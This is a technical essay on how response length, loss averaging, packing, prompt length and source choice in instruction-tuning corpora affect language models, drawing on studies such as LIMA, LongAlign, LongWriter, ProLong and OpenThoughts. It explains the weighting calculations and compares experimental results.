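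*LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026) describes the same square-root weighting in instruction tuning itself. The model is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one, so the weighting depends on the number of hidden tokens in each example. Its training examples differ in length by up to a factor of 100. According to the report, both simpler rules have drawbacks, since long sequences dominate under token averaging and example averaging "encourages brevity".

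The report doesn't explain the second effect, but in an ordinary next-token model the cause could be the end-of-text marker, which appears once in every response. Under example averaging, the marker after a 10-token answer counts 100 times as much as the one after a 1,000-token answer, so the model learns when to stop mostly from short answers.

### How much of LIMA is wikiHow

LIMA's 1,000 examples are a convenient test case because Zhou and colleagues give the average response length for each source. The table below treats every response from a source as having that average length. The last two columns are calculated from the first two:

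| Source | Examples | Average response, tokens | Share at α = 0 | Share at α = 1/2 | Share at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | 20% | 35.0% | 52.9% |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 | 20% | 18.9% | 15.5% |
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 | 20% | 18.8% | 15.3% |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 | 20% | 15.0% | 9.7% |
| r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 | 15% | 10.2% | 6.0% |
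| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 92 | 5% | 2.0% | 0.7% |

At $\alpha = 1$, wikiHow contributes 200 × 1,811 = 362,200 of the 685,300 supervised tokens. At $\alpha = 1/2$, the calculation uses the square root of 1,811, about 42.6, so wikiHow's weight is 200 × 42.6 ≈ 8,510 out of a total of 24,310.

Most of LIMA's examples are forum threads and other short pieces. How-to articles make up only a fifth of the examples but contain most of the supervised tokens. The researchers' own answers make up another fifth of the examples and less than a tenth of the supervised tokens. One wikiHow article has about as many supervised tokens as 20 responses from Super-NaturalInstructions.

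Zhou and colleagues trimmed texts longer than 2,048 tokens for training. The wikiHow articles averaged 1,811 tokens, so quite a few were probably over the limit. If the published averages are from before the trimming, wikiHow's real token share was lower than calculated here. For example, if half the articles had 1,000 tokens and the other half had 2,622, trimming would reduce the average from 1,811 to about 1,518 and wikiHow's share to 48%.

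The other problem affects only the square-root column. The calculation takes the square root of a source's average length, which is higher than the average of the square roots of the individual lengths, so it overstates the weight of any source whose lengths vary a lot. Apart from the trimming, the calculation is exact for the other two columns.

### Batches and packing

A training program that weights tokens equally within each batch can still weight them unequally over the whole run. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026), a study of models that generate speech tokens, points out that when a program averages the loss over each batch's tokens separately, a token counts for more if its batch has few supervised tokens. Suppose a program groups responses of similar length, eight to a batch. Each token has a weight of 1/400 in a batch of 50-token responses and 1/16,000 in a batch of 2,000-token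 responses. In both batches, each response gets one eighth of the weight, so every response counts equally over the run even though the program averages over tokens.

As a simple remedy, the study tests dividing the summed loss of every batch by the same constant. According to the study, these weights also don't translate directly into changes to the model, because AdamW, the optimiser used for both LIMA and Rufus-Air, rescales each update based on earlier gradients.

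Packing causes a related problem. Processors handle a batch as a rectangular block, so all its sequences must have the same length. The traditional solution is padding, which fills short sequences with meaningless tokens and wastes computation. Packing fills the space with other examples instead. *Packing Analysis* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions. Random packing joins conversations end to end and cuts the result into equal lengths, so a request can be in one sequence and its answer in the next. Greedy packing sorts conversations by length and fits as many whole ones into each sequence as it can.

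Packing can greatly reduce training time. In *Hierarchical Balance Packing*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025) used it to cut the time for tuning on the Tülu 3 corpus, with a maximum length of 128,000 tokens, from 38.0 GPU-days to 5.2.

Bai, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *LongAlign*, showed how packing changes the weights. If the program averages over the tokens in each pack and then over the $K$ packs, the loss is

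$$L_{\text{packed}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\sum_{i \in k} L_i}{\sum_{i \in k} n_i}$$

where $L_i$ is the summed loss of example $i$. Every pack counts equally, however many examples it holds. Imagine two packs. One has a single example, a question about a book, with the book itself in the prompt and a 200-token answer. The other has nine short chats, also with 200-token answers. All ten examples have the same number of supervised tokens, so both token averaging and example averaging would give each of them 10% of the weight. Packing gives the question about the book 50% and each chat 5.6%. The book is masked and adds nothing to the loss itself, but it takes up the space that other examples would have shared.

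The correction in LongAlign is to multiply each example's summed loss by $K/(n_i M)$, where $M$ is the number of examples, and to add up the results within each pack instead of averaging them. The $K$ then cancels:

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{K L_i}{n_i M} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{L_i}{n_i}$$

This is example averaging, so the correction removes the effect of packing and sets $\alpha$ to 0. A developer who prefers token averaging could multiply by $K/\sum_j n_j$ instead.

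Bai and colleagues tested the correction on two models with 50 questions about long texts, and GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10. Scores rose from 5.76 to 6.21 for ChatGLM3-6B and from 5.89 to 6.10 for Llama 2 7B. On other tests, summaries improved for both models, but scores for answering questions about a single document fell by about one point out of 100.

Yao and colleagues found a much larger cost. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Tülu 3 and about 2,000 long examples from a set called LongCite, changing only how they normalised the loss:

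| Method | General tasks | LongBench | Ruler at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, with no division | 56.7 | 42.5 | 65.2 |
| Example averaging | 55.5 | 42.9 | 46.1 |
| Token averaging within each batch | 56.6 | 41.6 | 67.5 |
| Division by a global average token count | 58.2 | 43.1 | 70.8 |

LongBench and Ruler both test long inputs, and Ruler relies on synthetic tasks like finding a fact hidden in a long text. Example averaging scored more than 20 points below token averaging on Ruler but slightly above it on LongBench. The researchers' own method did best overall. It divides by an average taken over the whole global batch, so the divisor no longer varies with the contents of each small batch.

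The two papers don't really agree about example averaging. They used different models, data and tests, and averaging may help with open-ended answers about long texts while hurting retrieval from them. But the drop on Ruler is large enough that LongAlign's correction is not a safe default for every mixture.

### Rufus-Air by examples and by tokens

In Rufus-Air's corpus of 9.01 million examples, the gap between the two kinds of share is wide even for broad categories. Chang and colleagues publish both. The last column, the average per example, follows from their figures:

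| Category | Examples | Example share | Supervised tokens | Token share | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General agent | 3,568,388 | 39.6% | 3.84 billion | 14.2% | 1,080 |
| General chat | 1,599,070 | 17.7% | 3.30 billion | 12.2% | 2,060 |
| Science and engineering | 1,359,334 | 15.1% | 2.37 billion | 8.8% | 1,740 |
| Mathematics | 1,146,108 | 12.7% | 7.96 billion | 29.4% | 6,950 |
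| Code | 792,807 | 8.8% | 4.25 billion | 15.7% | 5,360 |
| Coding agent | 549,222 | 6.1% | 5.32 billion | 19.7% | 9,690 |

"Agent" data are examples of a model using tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. General agent data are the largest category by number of examples, with more than three times as many as mathematics, but mathematics has twice as many supervised tokens because its responses contain long reasoning. Coding agent data rank last by examples but second by supervised tokens. With square-root weighting, and assuming every example has the average number of supervised tokens for its category, general agent data would again rank first, with about 26% of the total weight, ahead of mathematics with 21%.

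Preprocessing also affects these numbers. Chang and colleagues first converted all 17 datasets to one conversation format, repaired faulty records and dropped those without a supervised reply. They then split conversations at the end of each completed response, keeping tool calls together with their results and the steps that follow. A chat with five separate requests can therefore become five examples, with the earlier exchanges included in the later ones as masked context. This raises the number of examples and the amount of text to process but doesn't multiply the supervised tokens, so a long chat would count for more under example averaging and about the same under token averaging.

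Of the corpus's 44.5 billion tokens, 27.0 billion, or 60.8%, are supervised. The rest are system messages, users' requests, tool output and other context. A chart based on all tokens could therefore also be misleading, because agent data can include long tool results that the model receives as input but isn't trained to produce. Chang and colleagues also capped sequences at 120,000 tokens, including this context, so a long session could exceed the limit even if the model wrote little of it.

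Many developers publish only a chart of how many examples come from each source, and a reader can't tell from that which of two sources counts for more. In the Med42-v2 list, for example, MedMCQA has about 180,000 examples and Stack Exchange about 64,000. If each exam response is only about five tokens, a letter and little else, MedMCQA supplies 0.9 million supervised tokens. At LIMA's average length, the Stack Exchange threads would supply about 34 million, nearly 40 times as many. But if the exam responses include explanations of 300 tokens each, MedMCQA supplies 54 million, more than Stack Exchange. To work out the actual weights, a reader would need to know the response lengths, how often training repeated each source, where it cut long texts, and how it averaged the loss across batches and packs.

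## What a model learns from the length of questions and answers

Response length affects when a model stops writing, as well as a source's share of the loss. Every response ends with a supervised end-of-text marker, so a corpus of short answers trains a model to stop early. Instruction length affects where the model's answers come from. A long instruction usually contains a document that the response tends to draw on, while a one-line question has to be answered from what is stored in the model's weights.

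### Choosing examples by the length of the answer

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, tested a crude way to choose training data. They tuned Llama 2 7B on only the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses, out of 52,000. For comparison, they also tuned it separately on LIMA, on all of Alpaca, and on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5-Turbo had rated highest. GPT-4 then judged the models' answers to 1,030 instructions from five test sets. The model tuned on the longest responses beat the LIMA model on 46.3% of the instructions, lost on 28.3% and tied on the rest. It also beat the other two models, and it beat all three when Google's PaLM 2 was the judge.

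Zhou and colleagues chose LIMA's examples with great care, whereas text-davinci-003 generated Alpaca's for a few hundred dollars. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated most of the long responses only 3.5 out of 5, and the researchers who devised the rating method kept only examples that scored at least 4.5.

Model judges tend to favor long answers, which could explain the result. But the model tuned on LIMA and the one tuned on the responses Zhao and colleagues picked from Alpaca wrote answers of similar length on the five test sets, so answer length can't explain the preference there. The answers were similar in length even though LIMA's training responses were on average more than twice as long. This may be partly because the wikiHow articles inflate LIMA's average, since its other responses average only about 400 tokens.

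The evidence is less clear on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares each model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The model tuned on long Alpaca responses won 3.16% of its comparisons, against 2.74% for the LIMA model. Its answers were also about a third longer, which could easily account for such a small lead.

The researchers also tried to equalise answer lengths by preventing the models tuned on all of Alpaca and on the highest-rated examples from ending an answer before its 150th token. The judges still preferred the model tuned on long responses. This is a weak control, because a model forced to continue after it has finished answering will probably ramble. A better control used Mistral 7B, which would write more if the prompt asked for several paragraphs. The long-response model still won, although its answers averaged 184 tokens and the full-Alpaca model's averaged 197. People told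 to ignore length also preferred the long-response model, in 71.0% of 425 judgments, but they compared it only with the full-Alpaca model, not with LIMA.

A further experiment showed that something other than length matters a great deal. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo criticise and rewrite the same 1,000 long responses. The model tuned on the rewritten responses wrote slightly shorter answers than the one tuned on the originals, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was higher, at 6.00% compared with 3.16%.

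Choosing the longest responses also worked less well in other settings. Llama 2 13B did better when trained on LIMA than on the longest Alpaca responses. With Evol-Instruct, a set of 70,000 examples that ChatGPT made by developing Alpaca's instructions into harder ones, training on the 1,000 longest examples gave a win rate of 4.09% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Training on the 1,000 highest-rated gave 4.32%, with answers about 40% shorter. When GPT-4 compared the two models directly on the five test sets, the one trained on the longest examples did better, but by a smaller margin than with Alpaca.

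Filtering by length seems to work best when the pool is poor. Many Alpaca responses are a phrase or a single sentence, so keeping the longest removes many examples with little content. It probably also shifts the mix of tasks towards essays, plans and stories, which resemble the open-ended requests in the test sets. Neither advantage would carry over to a pool in which most answers are already long and detailed. Zhao and colleagues warn that length does not necessarily reflect quality. The 2026 medical models from Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues give a newer reason for caution, because the largest lost about half of its gain on HealthBench after a correction for length. A developer who selects long answers and then scores the resulting model with a judge that favours them may only be measuring the judge's preference.

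### The longest answer a model will write

The average length of LIMA's responses did not reliably predict how much its model wrote. The length of the longest responses in a corpus affects output length much more directly. In 2024, models that could read over 100,000 tokens still did not write much more than 2,000 words. *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight of them with requests for texts of up to 30,000 words, such as a history of the Roman Empire, and all eight reached roughly the same limit. Requests for more than 10,000 words sometimes produced shorter texts because the models refused more often.

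To find the cause, the researchers took 180,000 chat examples and made three versions of the set, each without the responses above a certain length. They tuned the same base model, GLM-4-9B, on each version:

| Longest response kept | Share of the examples kept | Longest answers after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

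The last two versions differ by only 1.9% of the examples, or roughly 3,400, but that difference doubled the model's limit. A developer who looked only at the average response length could easily miss these examples.

The end-of-text marker may explain this. In the first version, every response ends by its 500th word, so the model never trains on an answer that continues past that point. It saw much longer texts in pretraining and can presumably still produce them, but tuning taught it to end an assistant's reply within 500 words. This fits Zhou and colleagues' view that tuning mostly selects a format, although here the format also keeps the model from using an ability that users want.

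A teacher model can't easily fix the problem, because it has the same limit and a model trained on its responses learns that limit too. Bai and colleagues got around this by having GPT-4o first plan a text, with a word count for each paragraph, and then write it one paragraph at a time with the earlier ones in view. They produced 6,000 responses this way, most between 2,000 and 10,000 words long, and mixed them with the 180,000 chat examples, so the new responses made up about 3% of the total. After tuning, the model could write between 10,000 and 20,000 words in a single response.

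The extra examples taught the model to write long answers on request without making it long-winded in general. The researchers scored how close an answer came to the requested length, with 100 for an exact match and 0 for an answer less than a third as long as requested. The score rose from 0 to 80.3 when the prompt asked for 4,000 words or more, and stayed at about 84 when it asked for fewer than 500. GPT-4o's ratings of quality rose as well, though GPT-4o had also written the training responses and may have rated its own style more highly.

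Training on long responses alone did not teach the model to meet the longest length requests. In another run, Bai and colleagues replaced the 6,000 new examples with long texts from pretraining data, many of them web pages, and had a model write an instruction for each, much as Köksal and colleagues had done with reverse instructions. The score for the longest requests stayed at 0, which the researchers attribute to messy source texts and instructions unlike the ones real users write. If the generated instructions rarely mentioned a length, the model also had little chance to learn that a request for 5,000 words calls for an answer of that length.

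The way a program averages the loss also matters. Bai and colleagues found that example averaging gave worse results on long outputs, so they used token averaging instead. Yet Bai had also led the work on LongAlign, whose correction amounts to example averaging.

The 2,000-word limit and the corpora behind it are now out of date. Rufus-Air's mathematics and coding examples, for instance, are much longer than that on average. But the experiment is still a reason to check the longest responses in a mixture for each kind of task, because a corpus can have thousands of long mathematical solutions and no long essays. These results don't show that training on long solutions would help a model write longer essays.

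### Long prompts and trust in the prompt

*When Long Helps Short* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on input length. Zheng and colleagues tuned the same base model separately on five datasets, two with short examples and three with long ones, for one billion tokens each. The base model was ProLong, from *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2024). Gao and colleagues made it by training Llama 3 8B on another 40 billion tokens so that it could process up to 512,000 tokens at once. Developers already knew that further pretraining on long texts tends to hurt performance on short tasks, and Zheng and colleagues wanted to know whether tuning on long examples does the same.

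They gave each tuned model nine tests with short prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, code and common sense. In this table, the number of passes follows from the size of each dataset, ignoring any padding:

| Dataset | Examples | Average length, tokens | Passes in one billion tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 207,865 | 568 | 8.5 | 53.4 |
| Tülu 2 | 326,154 | 1,759 | 1.7 | 57.5 |
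| LongAlpaca | 11,998 | 9,358 | 8.9 | 58.2 |
| ChatQA2 | 128,000 | 9,548 | 0.8 | 58.3 |
| LongMIT | 64,397 | 78,716 | 0.2 | 57.8 |

Models tuned on any of the three long datasets scored higher overall on short tasks than models tuned on either short one, so long examples did not hurt overall performance on these tasks. Whether their length helped is less clear. Tülu 2 is less than a point behind the best long dataset, while UltraChat is four points behind Tülu 2. On HumanEval, a coding test, UltraChat scored 32.9, ChatQA2 44.5 and Tülu 2 49.4. UltraChat consists of general conversations and may have scored low because it contains too little code. The best evidence for an effect of length comes from LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage from its wider context. The long datasets scored between 68.8 and 71.5, and the short ones about 64.

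Zheng and colleagues then swapped parts between two of the models, the ones tuned on UltraChat and ChatQA2. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and seems to store many facts. Giving the UltraChat model the ChatQA2 model's attention modules raised its score on grade-school mathematics from 54.7% to 67.8%, while the reverse swap lowered the ChatQA2 model's score from 68.8% to 65.2%. Giving the UltraChat model the ChatQA2 model's feed-forward networks raised its accuracy at naming capital cities from 90.6% to 92.9%, and the reverse swap again lowered the ChatQA2 model's score. Tuning on ChatQA2 therefore did not make the model forget capital cities, and may have slightly improved its recall of them.

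However, a false statement in the prompt could mislead it. In one test item, the prompt contains the statement "Shijiazhuang is a new city in the USA", followed by a question about whether Shijiazhuang is in China. The model can answer from parametric knowledge, which is stored in its weights, or from contextual knowledge, which comes from the prompt. Zheng and colleagues counted the real-world answer as correct. The UltraChat model scored 99.8% and the ChatQA2 model 50%. When they mixed the two datasets in different proportions, the score moved gradually between these extremes.

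They conclude that short tuning data make a model overconfident in its stored knowledge and long data make it overconfident in what it reads. The 50% score is hard to interpret, though. If every item had the form of the Shijiazhuang question, a model that always followed the prompt would score close to zero, and a score of 50% could mean that the model followed the prompt about half the time. The score could also come from a model that gave the same answer to every question in a balanced set.

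The researchers repeated the test in three other areas. These are some of their results, as the percentage of answers that matched the real world:

| UltraChat : ChatQA2 | Technology | Celebrities | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 : 0 | 59 | 65 | 77 |
| 9 : 1 | 51 | 62 | 71 |
| 5 : 5 | 39 | 53 | 62 |
| 1 : 9 | 30 | 49 | 53 |
| 0 : 10 | 34 | 44 | 48 |

The direction is the same in all three areas, which makes a real shift towards the prompt more likely. But the shift is between 21 and 29 points instead of 50, and not perfectly steady. In technology, even the UltraChat model gave the real-world answer only 59% of the time.

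It is much less certain that length caused the shift. ChatQA2 has long examples because it consists largely of questions about documents, and the right response to such a question is whatever the document says. UltraChat's responses come mostly from what a teacher model had learned in training. A model tuned on ChatQA2 is therefore repeatedly trained to rely on the prompt, and it might learn the same habit from short documents. A question about a shop's address, asked after a 100-word notice that the shop has moved, rewards reliance on the prompt just as a question about a whole book would.

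Mixing the datasets doesn't show whether length makes the model rely on the prompt, because each step that adds long examples also adds document-based questions. The datasets also differ in repetition. With a budget of one billion tokens, training goes through UltraChat eight or nine times but doesn't finish ChatQA2 once. A cleaner experiment would keep ChatQA2's questions and answers but cut each document down to the paragraph that contains the answer. If the model still relied on the prompt just as much, length would not be the cause. Running the same conflict test on the other three tuned models would also help, especially Tülu 2, whose examples are short but include academic tasks with passages to read.

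Until someone separates the two explanations, the safer lesson is about the kind of question. A corpus of mostly document-based questions may produce a model that accepts false claims in a prompt, and a corpus of mostly questions without documents may produce one that ignores information in the prompt. Either tendency can be appropriate. A model should reject a false claim about Shijiazhuang, but if a user pastes in a company's new refund policy, the model should follow it over the old one in its training data. The test counts only rejecting the prompt's claim as correct.

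Zheng and colleagues recommend a mixture, but their other results only partly support this. An equal split gave the best score on grade-school mathematics, but ChatQA2 alone gave the best score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They found no general rule for the proportions.

### Training on the instruction as well

When a prompt contains a long document and the answer is one line, ordinary instruction tuning makes little use of the example because the loss counts only the answer. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried setting the mask to 1 for the instruction as well as the answer, a method they call instruction modelling. In the earlier French translation example, the model would also learn to predict "Translate into French: The cat sleeps." The mask stays at 0 only for the markers that separate the parts of a conversation.

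Instruction modelling, which trains the model on instructions as well as responses, matters most when instructions are long compared with responses. In a set of tasks on scientific literature, the average instruction is 24.7 times as long as the average response, so instruction modelling gives the model over 25 times as much text to learn from. In Tülu 2 the ratio is 0.58, so the amount of text increases by a little over half. Shi and colleagues found a larger benefit for the science set than for Tülu 2.

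They published fuller results for seven smaller datasets. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 1.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of text-davinci-003. The base model is Llama 2 7B, and the third column follows from the average lengths:

| Tuning data | Instruction length ÷ response length | Responses' share of supervised text with instruction modelling | Win rate, responses only | Win rate, instruction modelling |
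|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan V2 and Dolly, selected for MMLU | 26.3 | 4% | 4.4% | 9.8% |
| Flan V2 and Dolly, selected for TyDi QA | 5.9 | 15% | 5.1% | 10.1% |
| Flan V2 and Dolly, selected for BBH | 3.3 | 23% | 36.2% | 44.2% |
| Dolly, best 3,000 | 0.64 | 61% | 13.4% | 15.1% |
| Alpaca, best 5,000 | 0.57 | 64% | 16.3% | 19.5% |
| Dolly, best 9,000 | 0.30 | 77% | 21.5% | 30.8% |
| LIMA | 0.09 | 91% | 33.1% | 32.9% |

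The datasets at the two ends of the table fit the pattern well. Instruction modelling more than doubled the win rate on the first, whose responses are extremely short, and did not improve it on LIMA. But the largest gain in percentage points came on the 9,000 Dolly examples, where responses are over three times as long as instructions, so the length ratio explains only part of the effect. Even after its win rate more than doubled, the model trained on the first dataset still loses to text-davinci-003 nine times out of ten.

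Shi and colleagues think instruction modelling reduces overfitting, because a model can quickly memorise a small set of short answers, and having to predict the instructions as well makes this harder. They compared the loss on responses alone for two models tuned on LIMA. With instruction modelling, the loss was higher on LIMA itself (1.45 against 1.37) but lower on unseen examples from Tülu 2 (1.17 against 1.32), as one would expect if the model had memorised less. Models tuned with instruction modelling also repeated the training responses less closely when given the training instructions again. In samples from Tülu 2, all with a ratio of about 10, the benefit shrank as the number of examples grew.

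The researchers also tried a more common remedy, a penalty for moving too far from the base model's predictions. On the 9,000 Dolly examples, this raised the average score on 18 standard tests from 45.5 to 49.3, the base model's level. But the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 2.28% to 0.04%, so the penalty had mostly prevented the model from learning to follow instructions. Instruction modelling raised the test average only to 48.0, but without a similar drop in the win rate.

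Another drawback of instruction modelling is that it trains the model to produce text that nobody chose as a good answer, including users' typing errors and, as Shi and colleagues point out, any harmful requests in the data. In a corpus of human exam questions with a teacher model's answers, it would also add the questions to the loss, so the model would learn from the exam writers' words as well as the teacher's. Shi and colleagues present the method as guidance for small datasets, not as a replacement for the usual mask. Very large corpora with long written-out reasoning have neither of the features that made it useful.

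### Whether reading long texts takes long examples

A developer who wants a model to handle whole books might expect to need tuning examples as long as books. Gao and colleagues found otherwise. They tuned ProLong on UltraChat, whose longest conversations have about 4,000 tokens, and replaced part of it with synthetic long examples. To make these, they had Llama 3 8B write questions and answers about random pieces of long documents, along with summaries of books. These are some of their scores on tasks with long inputs, mostly of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and in some cases 512,000:

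| Synthetic long data, share of tokens | Average of six task types | Answering from retrieved documents | Ranking documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.7 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| 1% | 54.1 | 57.0 | 38.3 |
| 3% | 53.5 | 56.4 | 37.9 |
| 10% | 53.9 | 55.5 | 36.1 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 48.8 | 18.8 |

The small differences up to 10% could be partly noise, but the drop at 50% is not. The same thing happened when the much larger Llama 3 70B wrote the synthetic data. Gao and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their final model only on UltraChat, which had also beaten Tülu 2 and ShareGPT in their tests on long texts. Zheng and colleagues later used the same base model and found UltraChat the worst of their five datasets on short tasks, so a developer could rank the same sources in opposite orders depending on the tests.

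In *Instella*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) at AMD write that tuning an open model of 3 billion parameters on long synthetic data "notably improves performance on long-context tasks", and they note that this contradicts ProLong's finding. Long synthetic examples made up 60% of the tokens in their tuning mixture, more than the share at which ProLong's scores collapsed. A teacher model built for long inputs wrote a question and answer about part of a book, and the researchers placed these after the whole book, up to 128,000 tokens. They also joined short documents together and asked about one of them.

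Gao and colleagues offered two explanations for why other teams found long examples useful. Those teams may have done too little training on long texts before tuning, so the tuning data made up for it. Or they may have tuned on far more short instruction data, which could weaken a model's ability to handle long texts unless the mixture also had long examples. Neither explanation fits Instella. Before tuning, it was also trained for long contexts on 40 billion tokens from Gao and colleagues' collection. Its tuning mixture had about 400 million tokens of short data, less than half as much as ProLong's.

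The tests differ too. Liu and colleagues tested question answering and finding facts in long texts, tasks that closely resemble their synthetic examples, while ProLong declined most at ranking documents. But ProLong also got worse at answering questions, so the difference in tests can't be the whole explanation. Model size, the choice of teacher and how each team built its examples could also matter, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

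ProLong has the stronger evidence for now, because Gao and colleagues published scores for five proportions on one base model, whereas Liu and colleagues report the improvement in a single sentence without figures. Instella's own training also lends some support to ProLong's side. Its last stage trained on preferences between pairs of answers, with no example longer than 2,000 tokens, and performance on long texts still improved. A model seems able to learn to read long texts mainly from further pretraining and to keep that ability through tuning on short examples. Writing long texts is different, since GLM-4-9B had also seen long documents in pretraining, but its answers were still no longer than those in its tuning data.

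## Whether a few good sources beat many

Most builders of general-purpose corpora assume that more sources are better. Users ask for all sorts of things, and no single website covers them all. A model can also pick up a source's quirks, such as wikiHow's titles, which nearly all begin with "How to", and adding other sources should dilute them. But if the size of the corpus is fixed, each new source displaces examples from the existing ones, which makes the corpus worse if the displaced examples were better.

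Zhou and colleagues ran an early test of variety alongside LIMA. They tuned a third model on 2,000 wikiHow examples in the experiment described earlier, where filtering Stack Exchange threads raised the grade ChatGPT gave by half a point. The wikiHow model got significantly lower grades than the model tuned on filtered threads, which the researchers attributed to wikiHow's prompts all being similar how-to questions. Quantity seemed to matter much less, because training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not raise the grade.

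LIMA acknowledges that Stack Exchange and wikiHow can differ in more than the variety of their questions. Length could also affect the comparison, since LIMA's wikiHow responses are more than three times as long as its Stack Exchange ones. Trimming probably removed the endings of some wikiHow articles, along with the end-of-text marker.

A more basic problem with using this experiment to argue for many sources is that Stack Exchange is also a single source. The comparison suggests that varied questions are better than uniform ones, but not that adding a second website would help. Stack Exchange has communities on cooking, law and physics, so it may well be more varied than a dozen datasets of school mathematics.

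### Different questions, same teacher

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, tested sources on a much larger scale. Their OpenThoughts project makes open training data for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They compared 27 sources of code questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science. They took 31,600 questions from each source, repeating questions if there were too few, and had DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, answer all of them, even when the source already had answers. They then tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set and gave every model the same eight tests, three in mathematics, three in code and two in science.

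Using one teacher separates the value of the questions from the value of the answers. Zhou and colleagues compared wikiHow with Stack Exchange, which differ in both their questions and the people answering them, so either could explain the difference in results. Here the teacher, the starting model and the number of examples stay the same, so any difference comes from the questions and the answers they elicit from the teacher.

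The separation isn't perfect, because harder problems get longer solutions, so the number of supervised tokens still varies between sources. DeepSeek-R1 also gets some questions wrong, probably more of the hard ones. That may not matter much, since the researchers later tried several ways of removing bad answers and none gave a significant improvement.

These are some of the results, with scores averaged over the tests in the source's own subject and over all eight:

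| Source of questions | Subject | Own subject | All eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, code golf | Code | 25.3 | 38.8 |
| OpenCodeReasoning, programming contests | Code | 27.5 | 38.4 |
| Stack Exchange, code review | Code | 13.5 | 33.4 |
| Git commits from OctoPack | Code | 12.2 | 32.1 |
| Real-world software engineering problems | Code | 10.7 | 30.5 |
| Requests for database queries | Code | 7.0 | 21.6 |
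| Stack Exchange, physics | Science | 43.2 | 34.3 |
| Organic chemistry textbooks | Science | 45.3 | 34.0 |
| PubMedQA | Science | 31.4 | 25.6 |
| Stack Exchange, biology | Science | 34.8 | 25.1 |

Code golf questions, which ask programmers to solve a puzzle with the shortest program they can, gave the best overall score of any code source, 17.2 points above the worst. Physics questions from Stack Exchange ranked first among science sources. But the code review community ranked in the middle of the code sources, and biology ranked third from last in science, so knowing that a corpus contains "Stack Exchange" doesn't help much in judging its value.

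It didn't seem to matter who wrote the questions either. A model trained on mathematics questions written by a language model scored 58.8 on the mathematics tests, and one trained on the mostly human-written NuminaMath scored 58.5.

The answers still matter a lot. In a later experiment on code, the average score was 42.3 when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers as the teacher, 44.2 with QwQ-32B, and only 29.0 with Phi-4-reasoning-plus. QwQ-32B was the best teacher even though it scored lower than DeepSeek-R1 on the tests. A bad choice of teacher can apparently lower scores nearly as much as a bad choice of questions.

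### From one source to sixteen

For each subject, Guha and colleagues then built datasets from the top 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 sources in their ranking. Each dataset had 31,600 questions, split equally among its sources, so with 16 sources each supplied 1,975.

For code, the average over all eight tests rose from 39.9 with one source to 41.3 with two, then fell to 38.6 with four, 37.0 with eight and 36.4 with sixteen. Science scored 33.6 with one source and 33.7 with two, but only 30.8 with sixteen. Mathematics did best with one source, at 37.6, but didn't decline steadily as sources were added. Eight sources (35.8) beat both two (34.3) and four (34.7), and sixteen again came last. The researchers concluded that the quality of sources matters more than their diversity, and that one or two per subject is enough.

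However, this experiment changes variety and average quality together, because each step down the ranking adds weaker sources to the mixture. Comparing the mixture's score with the average score of its sources alone roughly separates them. If mixing had no effect, the two scores should be about the same. The table shows this comparison for the tests in each subject, assuming that sources were ranked by their average score over all eight tests. Guha and colleagues list only 14 science sources, so the last science figures are calculated as if the largest mixture contained all of them.

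| Sources mixed | Code: mixture | Code: sources alone | Mathematics: mixture | Mathematics: sources alone | Science: mixture | Science: sources alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 25.3 | 60.1 | 58.8 | 42.0 | 43.2 |
| 2 | 27.3 | 26.4 | 55.9 | 58.7 | 44.8 | 44.3 |
| 4 | 24.2 | 24.4 | 56.0 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 42.9 |
| 8 | 21.8 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 56.6 | 41.4 | 40.3 |
| 16 | 20.8 | 17.8 | 50.3 | 54.4 | 40.3 | 36.5 |

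The first row should be a repeat of the same experiment, but its scores differ by up to 2.2 points, so the smaller gaps further down mean little. The gaps in the last row are larger. The largest mixtures scored 3.0 points above the average of their sources in code and 3.8 above in science, but 4.1 below in mathematics. In code and science, the decline therefore seems to come from adding weaker sources, and mixing reduced it. In mathematics, mixing itself also seems to have done some harm, for no obvious reason.

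Even where mixing helped, variety may not be the reason. A model may learn most of what it can from code golf in the first few thousand questions. Cutting the number from 31,600 to 1,975 would then do little harm, and the mixture would do better than expected from a simple average.

The results are good evidence for leaving out weak sources but much weaker evidence for keeping the number of sources small, because nobody has yet compared two good sources with sixteen equally good ones. Sixteen equally good sources may be hard to find, though. Only five of the 27 code sources, including the best itself, came within two points of the best overall.

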